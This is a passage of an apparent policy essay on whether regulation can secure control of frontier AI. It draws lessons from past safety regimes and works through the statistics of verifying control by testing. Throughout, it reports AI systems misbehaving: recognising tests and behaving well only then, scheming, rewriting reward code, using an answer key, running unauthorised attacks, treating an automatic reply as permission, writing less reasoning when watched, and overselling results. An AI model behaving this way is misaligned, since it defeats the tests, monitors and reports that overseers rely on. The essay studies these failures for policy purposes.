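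Similarly, a developer's licence would no longer control an AI model once it was stolen. A stolen model would be harder to contain than the virus in one respect, because a government can stop cattle lorries within hours but has no similar means of keeping a computer file in one county. But its use may be easier to limit, since a virus needs only an animal to infect and a frontier model needs expensive chips to run.

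In November 2007, a faulty valve at Merial released live virus into the drains again. This time it got no further, because the government had made better drains a condition of Merial's new licence. Merial was still making mistakes with the same virus as in the summer, but the government had now enforced a precaution that engineers already understood.

### How much the failures prove

These four cases were chosen because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often such rules fail. Most licensed reactors and certified airliners never have a serious accident, and Spratt describes the safety record of Britain's high-security laboratories as "excellent (albeit not perfect)". He credits much of that record to investigators who found the causes of earlier accidents and to laboratories that acted on the findings.

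These cases are also weak evidence about why the rules failed. The regulator was close to the organisation it supervised at Chernobyl, Boeing and Pirbright, but regulators may be just as close at sites that had no accident. Suppose a country has 200 licensed sites, four of them have serious accidents, and all four have a regulator that is close to the operator. If half of the 200 sites have such a regulator, all four accidents would fall in that half by chance only about 6% of the time, so closeness looks like a cause. If 196 of them do, the same thing would happen by chance 92% of the time, so the pattern is almost no evidence that closeness causes accidents. Investigators who visit only the four sites cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they don't learn how common close regulators are at the other sites.

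The bank study is stronger in this respect because it compares loans under two sets of rules instead of starting from a disaster. The two leaks at Pirbright also allow a comparison, but with only one event on each side. Both comparisons suggest that how a rule is designed and enforced matters more than whether it exists.

Warnings of catastrophe have the same selection problem. Shariatmadari responds to Yudkowsky and Soares by pointing out that history is also full of predicted disasters that never happened, from Malthus's famines to the Y2K computer bug. Yudkowsky himself once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. Shariatmadari adds that someone with such a record can still be right. Lists of ignored warnings and false alarms are both easy to compile, and neither shows how likely a particular warning is to be correct.

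A licensed site that stays safe in 99 years out of 100 might have a good record by ordinary industrial standards. But if ten AI developers each had an independent 1% chance per year of irreversibly losing control of an AI system, the chance that none would do so in 20 years would be 0.99^200, or about 13%.

AI may also be harder to control than these older hazards because an AI agent may recognise a test and act differently in it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to work out how their scorer could be fooled. The flaw in the Chernobyl rods was present whether or not anyone was watching, so engineers who lowered the rods under the right conditions could measure the surge, as they did in 1983. Inspections likewise did not change how the virus at Pirbright behaved.

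In these cases, only people at the banks studied the overseers, and a supervisor can question, fine or dismiss people. An AI regulator might have to deal with both a developer that chooses convenient tests and a system that behaves well only during them. A system's ability to reason could also help, because a well-trained agent, unlike a reactor, might report a flaw that its developer had missed. However, none of the agents did so in July 2026.

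In all four cases, someone could also have reduced the danger with an existing method. The cases are therefore evidence about whether governments can make operators use such methods, but they offer little evidence about what a law can do when no method exists.

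## Whether a law can force a missing control method into existence

A technology-forcing law sets a standard that no company can yet meet, gives a deadline, and leaves companies to find the method. If such a law could produce a way of controlling frontier AI, the case for a halt would lose its second premise, that a rule can make developers do only what somebody already knows how to do.

### Cars and the Clean Air Act

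Equitable Growth (2016), an American economic research group, calls the US Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous technology-forcing law in the country's history. The law required new cars to emit 90% less by 1975, according to the *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change* from the Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces it. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) explain in *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price* that Congress based the limits on health rather than cost and deliberately set them beyond what existing technology could do. Carmakers faced fines of up to $10,000 for each car sold in breach of the limits.

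Carmakers said they could not comply. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of industry warnings, quotes their trade association telling the Senate that manufacturers would have to shut down. John German, a former EPA official, told Hagerty that the government had mandated "technology that nobody knew how to do at the time".

Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that the companies lobbied for delay but also worked on the problem with two suppliers, Corning Glass and Engelhard. They concentrated on the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over metals that speed up the breakdown of pollutants. Leaded petrol would have ruined the converter, but Engelhard found that it would keep working on unleaded. The EPA then ordered petrol stations to make unleaded fuel available from January 1975, which no carmaker could have arranged alone.

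Most new cars had converters in 1975, but the original limits took effect years late. The figures below, from Chen and colleagues, are federal limits in grams per mile:

| Pollutant | 1974 limit | Original target | 1975 limit | Target took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 3.0 | 0.41 by 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 28 | 3.4 by 1975 | 15 | 1981, with waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.1 | 0.4 by 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 |

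The temporary limits of 1975 still achieved 58% of the remaining cut in hydrocarbons and 53% of the cut in carbon monoxide. By 1981 most new cars had a better converter, which also reduced nitrogen oxides and used a computer and an oxygen sensor to work efficiently. About a third of the petrol cars of 1981 and 1982 had waivers that let them emit up to 7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Chen and colleagues report estimates that emission controls added between $875 and $1,350, in 2002 dollars, to the cost of a 1981 car. The industry survived this large expense.

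The law led to less invention than its reputation suggests, because the companies were improving a device whose principle engineers already understood. They fought the limits more over cost than over feasibility. The Act, helped by a change in the fuel, turned an unreliable and expensive device into a standard part.

### California's electric cars

In 1990 California's air board required the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they offered in the state emission-free by 1998, 5% by 2001 and 10% by 2003. In practice that meant battery-powered cars.

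In 1996 the board dropped the quotas for all years before 2003, after a panel of battery experts advised that good enough batteries would not be ready in time. Later changes let carmakers meet much of the 2003 quota with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. Carmakers blamed the batteries, while critics thought the companies did not want to sell a product that competed with their existing cars. General Motors leased a working electric car, the EV1, from 1996, but its first version could travel less than 100 miles on a charge. Electric cars became common many years later, running on lithium-ion batteries, which companies had first sold for portable electronics.

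The mandate's target was easy to count. Each electric car reduced pollution a little, and a faulty one could be repaired. The Clean Air Act had the same advantages, so they cannot be enough to make a technology-forcing rule succeed. Carmakers in 1970 were much closer to a cheap catalytic converter than carmakers in 1990 were to a cheap, long-lasting battery.

### When a deadline pays for research

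A deadline makes a company look for a method only if the search seems worth the money. Suppose a company would lose $50 billion if the government enforced a standard it had not met, and research costing $5 billion has a 30% chance of finding a way to meet the standard. The research has an expected value of 30% of $50 billion, or $15 billion, so the company pays for it.

Now suppose the company thinks that if it fails, there is only a 20% chance that the government will enforce the rule. The research is then worth

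*q* × *V* × *e* = 0.3 × $50 billion × 0.2 = $3 billion

where *q* is the chance that the research succeeds, *V* the loss if the government enforces the rule against a company that has not complied, and *e* the chance of enforcement. The company saves its $5 billion and lobbies instead. Chrysler may have reasoned in this way. It spent only 10% to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford did, and Chen and colleagues report concerns that it was deliberately stalling, though it was also a smaller firm with less to invest.

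A rule on AI developers could be easier to enforce than the rule on cars. Strict enforcement in 1975 might have stopped factories from making cars at all, whereas a developer whose next model fails the standard can keep selling its current one. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript that favours a slowdown, points out that governments could stop all work on more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use today's chatbots.

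But enforcement does not change *q*. If the research has a 1% chance of success, it is worth only $500 million to the company even when enforcement is certain. A rational company would not pay $5 billion for it, and the standard would act as a ban until someone met it. If control were impossible in principle, as some argue, *q* would be zero.

Regulators also have trouble finding out what *q* is, because companies gain by understating it. The carmakers of 1970 were wrong, or at least exaggerated, when they said the limits would shut them down. AI developers' statements that they cannot yet fully align their models are more credible, because independent critics and the companies' own incident reports support them. The developers could still be too pessimistic about what a determined effort would achieve.

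### What an AI law would measure

An inspector can put a car on rollers and check its exhaust against a limit in grams per mile. A law on AI agents could set a similar limit on how often they exceed their authority in a standard set of tasks, and tighten it every year. Such a limit could well force progress against everyday failures. If agents deleted files without permission 90% less often, companies would lose about 90% fewer files this way, and they could restore many of the files they still lost from backups.

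Partial progress counts for less when one failure would be irreversible. Suppose a system has 10,000 opportunities to escape for good and takes each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. It is almost certain to escape. If researchers make it ten times less likely to take each opportunity, the chance that it escapes at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A second tenfold improvement would bring this down to about 10%. Cutting a car's emissions by 90% removes 90% of its pollution, but the same cut in this system's tendency to escape removes little more than a third of the danger. Developers would have to come close to a complete solution before the public was much safer from this kind of failure.

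No one knows what to measure to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. In their October 2026 review of evidence on loss of control, Uuk and colleagues say no validated model shows how properties such as deception and self-preservation combine to cause it. They add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because a responsible researcher would not create the necessary conditions.

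Even a good measure can give misleading results. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleaner during it, a fraud that John German helped to uncover. An AI model may come to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to.

### How well present methods work

The most dependable methods limit what a model can do even if it misbehaves. OpenAI cut its training clusters off from the internet after the Hugging Face break-in, and engineers can test such a barrier by attacking it. An OpenAI agent still found a gap in the company's internet restrictions that September, so these methods are imperfect, but people know how to find and fix such gaps.

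Attempts to train bad behaviour out of a model have a poorer record. Uuk and colleagues mostly assess evidence of danger, but one study in their review also tested remedies. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat. Some models then rewrote the program that calculated their reward, in fewer than 1% of attempts, although nobody had trained them to do so. The researchers tried retraining the models not to cheat and, separately, training meant to make them harmless, but neither eliminated the behaviour. The low rate and the artificial tasks limit how far the result applies to commercial models, but it does show that training can remove the more obvious cheating and still leave a rare fault in place.

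Retraining can also teach a model to behave well only when it recognises a test. MIRI cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who studied training models not to scheme and found that models sometimes recognised a test and behaved innocently in order to pass, when they would otherwise have failed. A falling failure rate might then mean that the training worked, that the model got better at spotting tests, or both.

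Developers' third method is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. This looked promising after the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents had written openly that they were exceeding their task. Monitoring became harder with the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to 80,000 Hours, it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. It also recognised about half of the safety tests as tests. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company that they could not tell whether it was safe.

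A model that writes less may not be hiding anything, but its monitors have less to read. The finding about tests also shows how quickly evidence in this field becomes outdated. Uuk and colleagues, using studies of models from mid-2025 or earlier, judged it "weakly implausible" that models had much situational awareness, which includes the ability to distinguish a test from real use. The strongest study they assessed supported that judgment. A year later, testers had to account for this awareness in one of the most capable models in the world.

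### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the October 2026 release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what people had authorised.

This is the clearest recent case of a developer missing its own standard. OpenAI had a test that revealed the fault, and it stopped a valuable product because of the result. A law that required such tests and forbade release after a failure would have had the same effect on a company less willing to lose the money. But OpenAI had no way to correct the fault in time for the planned release. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra, even though it was newer and OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its safety work.

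One model doesn't establish a trend, and OpenAI may have set a stricter standard after its embarrassment in July. But the case counts against the hope that alignment will improve by itself as models become more capable.

### An extra year or two

Even if a legal deadline cannot produce a control method, a law might give researchers more time to find one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. He gives two reasons for changing his views. First, AI has begun to help build its successors, which he says has greatly sped up progress since the summer of 2026. Second, a swarm as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage.

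Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense when campaigners first proposed one in 2023, because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people much. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in the relevant ways, so researchers have something to study. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment.

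The Indian Express reports that he would spend the time on operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. A developer can improve its operations with what it already knows, by answering alerts properly or closing gaps in its networks, but alignment and interpretability may need ideas that nobody has had.

Sam Altman told a podcast that developers may have to slow down to allow "society to harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hospitals could use an extra year to repair their software, even if alignment researchers learned nothing in that time. A slowdown would therefore help against hackers and clumsy AI agents, but it would help less against a system that could outwit the people defending the hospitals.

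### How much delay is enough

The main objection is that time helps only if research is making progress, and fast enough. Let *S* be the safety research still needed, in months of work at today's pace, *C* the months until dangerous systems arrive, *d* the delay that a law adds and *r* the pace of safety research compared with today's. The research finishes in time if

(*C* + *d*) × *r* ≥ *S*

Suppose that dangerous systems are 24 months away and that a law delays them by 12. If researchers need 30 months to develop a control method, the delay gives them enough time, but if they need 60, they are still two years short. If they are making no progress, *r* is zero and no delay is long enough, which is close to Hanson's complaint about a pause.

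Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project thinks *S* is large. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he writes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if companies use AI to speed up safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

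Lifland also estimates how much time Amodei's measures would gain. All his figures are medians from a model of AI progress, with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| A wait of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

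A six-week delay to one pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the developer's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The longer waiting period would therefore provide about a sixth of the shorter delay Amodei hopes for, at least before AI research becomes fully automated. Lifland's estimate is also generous because it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei would also let the agency lengthen the wait, and his limits on capability would add to the delay, but these measures would have to account for most of that year's delay.

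A law could also raise *r*. A developer that trains fewer new models has spare computing power, which it could rent to customers or give to safety research, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes in discussing rules on how companies allocate it. In the example with 60 months of work left, a 12-month delay fails at today's pace but succeeds if the pace doubles, because 36 months at twice the pace would complete 72 months of work. Doubling the computers would not necessarily double the pace, since a shortage of good ideas or trustworthy tests may be holding researchers back.

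### Whether safety research is catching up

The evidence is strongest for methods that assume a model may misbehave, such as barriers and monitoring. These improved quickly once OpenAI prioritized them, and a year's delay would almost certainly improve them further.

The evidence on alignment itself is mixed at best. Models exploited flaws in their tests in 2024 and were still doing so in 2026. MIRI cites a 2025 study by Apollo Research that found more scheming in more capable models, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than the model before it. These comparisons use different tests, and advocates of a halt selected several of them. They do not show that *r* is zero, because researchers may have learned a great deal that has not yet changed how the newest models behave. But they also do not support the idea that alignment is catching up with capability, and Amodei's year or two would be enough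 only if the remaining problem were fairly small.

Developers hope to close the gap by having AI do much of the safety research. Amodei's waiting period, which exempts such work, would then slow capability gains without slowing the search for a control method. But the results would be hard to trust. Greenblatt (2026), whom MIRI also cites, reports that current models regularly oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. These habits are a nuisance in ordinary software, where the program eventually crashes and exposes the mistake. In alignment research, a wrong answer might look right until somebody relied on it to control a much more capable system.

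## Whether an outsider can check that a system is under control

If a developer claims that it, or an AI system working for it, has found a way to control frontier models, a regulator has to decide whether to believe the claim. Nobody can predict a model's future behaviour from its parameters, so the obvious check is to test the system many times and count how often it exceeds its limits. The regulator can then enforce a law requiring control only as well as those tests detect failures.

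### How many clean tests are enough

The earlier figure of 300 million tests for Russell's limit on extinction risk comes from a general rule. If a system has a chance *p* of failing in any one trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. A regulator who wants 95% confidence can rule out any *p* that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, a clean record shows that

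*p* < 3/*n*

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone raised it about AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Observing one failure at that rate would take about 1.14 million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers. Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Extrapolating from data on six real programs, they estimated that finding just the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

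Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure can justify only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. A good track record with earlier systems adds little, because if a method has succeeded *n* times in a row and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer whose last ten models all stayed under control could claim 11/12, or about 92%, for the next one, but only if it resembles the others, which a much more capable model may not.

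Certifiers approve airliner software that nobody has tested for a million years, because they also look at how engineers designed and checked it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini still thought such evidence was not enough for the strictest targets. In their view, a society can use the system with limited confidence, not use it, or openly set an easier target, which is a political decision about acceptable risk. An AI regulator has the same choices but lacks a complete specification to check a model against.

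They also noticed that faster computers had made very long test programmes feasible. The main doubt was now whether testers could trust the test set-up and the program that judges the results. The same seems true of AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a demanding hacking test on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026, and a typical run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million, which the largest developers could afford. But the runs would have to be independent. If the tester ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always reacted to a given scenario in the same way, the 3,000 runs would count as only 30 trials and could show at best that the failure rate was below about 1 in 10.

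### When the system recognises the test

The formula assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose instead that it recognises a share *q* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Its chance of failing a test is then *p*(1 − *q*) instead of *p*, and a clean record shows only that

*p* < 3/(*n*(1 − *q*))

With 3,000 tests and *q* at 0.9, only 300 of the tests reveal anything, so the limit rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

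| Share of tests recognised | Upper limit on failure rate after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 50% | 1 in 500 | 6 million |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 30 million |
| 99% | 1 in 10 | 300 million |

If the system recognises every test, no number of tests can show that it is under control. An examiner also doesn't know *q*, so two models with identical clean test records could carry very different risks.

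GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests, which by this formula would only double the limit. That is reassuring only if the tests it recognised were a random half. If they included every test that offered a chance to escape, the remaining tests would provide no evidence about whether it would escape, however many there were.

### How well models tell tests from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asking which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing would score 50% and perfect recognition 100%. The models scored between 76% and 89%,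 and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

The scores are rough. In one part of the study, every model tended to classify transcripts written by Claude as real use, so the mix of transcripts can change which model appears most aware. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly whether transcripts came from real use, a judgment a model might never make unprompted during ordinary work.

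Other evidence suggests that models often do consider whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's spoken awareness of tests rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, during a web research test, guessed which test it was taking from the style of the questions, then found the answer key and used it.

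Models also appear to recognise tests without mentioning it. Anthropic examined models' internal states and found signs that they recognised a test on about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The tests differ, so the gap between these figures is only suggestive, but an examiner who relies on what models write will probably underestimate *q*.

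### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. The clearest evidence that it may comes from the 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI of training models not to scheme. Covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' written reasoning about being in a test, and less common when they inserted such reasoning. Because the researchers altered the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. OpenAI says that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

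Later results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed such reasoning in open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. It also reports that when researchers increase or decrease evaluation awareness inside a model, the size and even the direction of the effect differ between models.

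In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on hazardous tasks, including some in which they control a simulated robot, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. But suspecting a test doesn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but it did the task because it decided that was probably what it was expected to do.

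The formula can allow for a partial effect. Let *k* be the failure rate in recognised tests as a fraction of the rate elsewhere. The limit becomes

*p* < 3/(*n*(1 − *q* + *kq*))

The DeepSeek figures give a *k* of 24/39, or about 0.62. With 3,000 clean tests and *q* at 0.9, the limit would be about 0.0015 instead of 0.01. If all systems were like this one, testers could correct for evaluation awareness.

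The comparison only weakly supports that hope, because the episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. A robot's unsafe act is also a different kind of failure from an attempt to escape. A system aiming to escape would have a strong reason to behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test, so *k* could be close to zero for escape attempts.

Vishwarupe and colleagues show how a model could appear to meet a legal limit in tests but break it in real use. Suppose a law tolerates scheming in at most 10% of real cases, and a model schemes in 5% of its tests. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate is 25%. They prove that an examiner cannot detect such a gap from an average score, no matter how many runs it includes. The examiner has to give the model the same task in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary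 use, and compare the results.

An examiner could not responsibly make this comparison for escape, because it would require a real chance to escape.

### Selsam's warning

Daniel Selsam, whom Clubic's *Ce chercheur chez OpenAI est catégorique* describes as having worked on training models at OpenAI for five years, expects reassuring test results to become nearly worthless. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, published in September 2026, he welcomes outside oversight of AI companies but argues that a more careful pace will not limit the long-term danger enough.

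His argument begins with the premises that training gives models goals nobody intended and that models sometimes do extreme things to achieve them. A system able to overpower people would also have many new ways to pursue such goals, so its good behaviour under supervision would be little reason to trust it unsupervised.

Selsam expects models to recognise the staged opportunities to misbehave that developers might hope to use as tests, because the models will read the safety rules and the code that runs them, and will know how much freedom they have. "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not," he writes. He thinks today's models may already be the most capable ones whose good behaviour in tests can count as evidence. In terms of the formula, he expects *q* to approach 1.

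Selsam doesn't measure how fast this is happening, and the best model in *EvalDetectBench* still misranked about one in nine pairs of transcripts. But a system could pass every test without recognising tests reliably, by behaving well unless it was sure that an opportunity to misbehave was real. Such a system would also behave well in most real use, so its everyday record would look good too. Developers could delay its first serious failure by keeping it unsure, for instance by making tests and real work look as alike as possible, but they could not tell from its behaviour whether they had succeeded.

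He also doubts that examiners will know what to look for. He accepts that basic precautions could have prevented the swarm attacks of 2026. But he argues that even somebody with a full list of the mistakes would not have predicted how the agents behaved, including that some sacrificed themselves for the group.

### What AISI found

Outside examiners have been more successful at showing that a model misbehaves than that it doesn't. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model attacked simulated software projects outside the scope of its task and carried the attack through to the end in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only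 certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on other targets.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. A rule that agents must ask permission before a risky step would therefore achieve little unless a person was available to refuse the request.

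AISI said the main limitation of these results was that the model was aware of the simulation. This could distort the results in either direction, since a model may behave better because it thinks people are watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. So the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in use. AISI concluded only that the model might attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

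Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that if a test shows a model *can* do something, that remains true even if the model behaves differently elsewhere, whereas a claim about how often it does so may not. A regulator can therefore use a failed test to refuse or restrict a model, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but has much weaker grounds for approving one that passed.

A gap in the institute's method supports part of Selsam's warning. The institute used past incidents to decide what to test for, and said that finding kinds of failure not seen in earlier models remained an "urgent and open technical question".

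AISI's hardest hacking test, made public in December 2026, shows that even a well-equipped examiner can misjudge its own work. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network with help from a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI also found that it had misconfigured a router, which gave the model a better starting position than intended. AISI says the results are a lower bound on what the models can do.

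### What examiners are allowed to see

AISI could at least run its own tests. The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI left out the company's safeguards, so METR could describe what the agents did during the Hugging Face break-in but could not say whether OpenAI now had its agents under control.

A developer that selects what an examiner sees can mislead the examiner without falsifying anything. Suppose a model fails 0.3% of the time. A set of 1,000 trials then has about a 5% chance of containing no failure. If the developer runs 20 such sets, with small changes to the instructions each time, the chance that at least one comes out clean is

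1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The developer can hand over the clean set and withhold the other 19. It might not intend to deceive anyone, because its engineers could sincerely believe the early sets had faulty instructions. An examiner who sees the record of every run would notice the missing sets, so a right to complete records is as important as a right to use the model.

Shora argues in the Hindustan Times that auditors need full access after release as well as during testing, because real-world data often makes models behave differently. An auditor with access at both stages could compare how a model behaves in each, as Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend.

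### Whether the usual legal tools are feasible

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each, they asked whether the necessary technical methods exist and whether American institutions could administer the rule. They found difficulties with all four:

| Legal tool | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty |
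|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The law may demand information that nobody can collect | Agencies need the expertise to identify and verify what matters |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Too many models, evasion, and coordination between agencies |
| Licensing | Standards are hard to define without knowing how people will use the model | Supervision and enforcement |
| Auditing | Uniform criteria that an agency can apply are hard to find | Auditors have to stay independent |

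Legislators can, for example, require watermarking, a hidden mark in AI output that lets others identify it, but experts dispute whether anyone can do this reliably for text. A requirement to prove that a frontier model is under control has the same problem. A developer that does not know the chance that its system will escape cannot disclose it, and an auditor cannot check the developer's figure without a test that measures that chance.

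Guha and colleagues want legislators to match each rule to a particular harm and to what companies and agencies can do. Applied to control, their advice would favour duties that an inspector can verify, such as keeping complete logs, reporting every case in which an agent left its limits, and showing that a system can be shut down within a set time. Meeting these duties would not prove that the system is under control, but a developer that fails to meet them probably does not have control.

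Their article covers AI in general, including bias and privacy, and some of it is out of date. In 2024 they doubted that language models added much to the danger of biological weapons, since Wikipedia gave similar pointers. A year later, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had previously been beyond them. The finding shows that a public body can get evidence on what models make possible, though it does not settle how likely an attack is. It is much harder to test what a model would do without supervision.

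### Testing the barriers instead

Examiners could also inspect the safeguards around a system. A network barrier, for example, behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, so *q* is zero.

AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. But the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The result also depends on the testers' skill, since a more skilled attacker might need less time.

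The same difficulty arises when the attacker is the system behind the barrier. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time to break into AISI's simulated company network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. An inspector who had tested the network only against the older model would have approved defences that the newer one could defeat. The network lacked some protections that a real one might have, including security staff who could respond to an attack, so the result does not show that every barrier would fail. But approval of a barrier should still name the model it has to contain, and should lapse when the developer puts a more capable model behind it.

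A developer could test the barriers around a new model by having the model attack a copy of them. A successful attack would show that the barriers were too weak, but a failed one might mean either that they were strong or that the model deliberately underperformed, as models sometimes do.

### Reading internal states

If examiners could tell from a model's internal states that it had recognised a test, they could discard that test. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests and its internal states show that it recognised 26% of them, the share Anthropic found in the coding test. The examiners would then have measured *q* instead of guessing it, and the other 2,220 tests would support a limit of 3/2,220, or about 0.00135.

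Researchers can also suppress the internal signs that a model recognises a test and see whether it behaves worse. This is probably the most direct way to estimate how much of a clean test record is due to awareness of the test rather than good behaviour.

These methods are still unreliable. Nobody has an independent record of what a model recognised, so a reading that finds no recognition may have missed it. Interfering with one internal signal may also change others, which would make the resulting behaviour hard to interpret. An outsider also needs access to the model's internals, which developers guard closely. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to work without such access so that more people could use it. A law could require developers to let approved examiners take these readings on the company's premises, much as Amodei's embedded evaluators would work there.

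### Watching real use

Continuous monitoring avoids the problem of artificial tests because it records what the system does in real use. If monitoring finds no serious breach in a million real tasks completed by a company's agents, the 3/*n* rule again implies that the rate of serious breaches for such tasks is probably below three in a million, provided that the monitor would detect such a breach and the tasks are reasonably independent.

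Very reliable software has earned its reputation through long use. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year, which engineers knew only because many copies had been used for a long time. A regulator could build a similar record for AI agents by giving them few permissions at first and adding more as they kept running without failures.

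However, each new permission would make the record weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another. If an agent had completed a million clean tasks on machines without a network connection, the regulator would still know little about what it would do with one, and would partly have to start counting again.

Monitoring also has to keep detecting misconduct as models improve, and AISI warned that it could become less reliable as models get harder to oversee. Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring and incident reporting after release, but think these are not enough for the most severe kinds of loss of control, because people might not be able to detect such an incident, trace it to a system or recover from it.

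## What rules and incidents changed in 2025 and 2026

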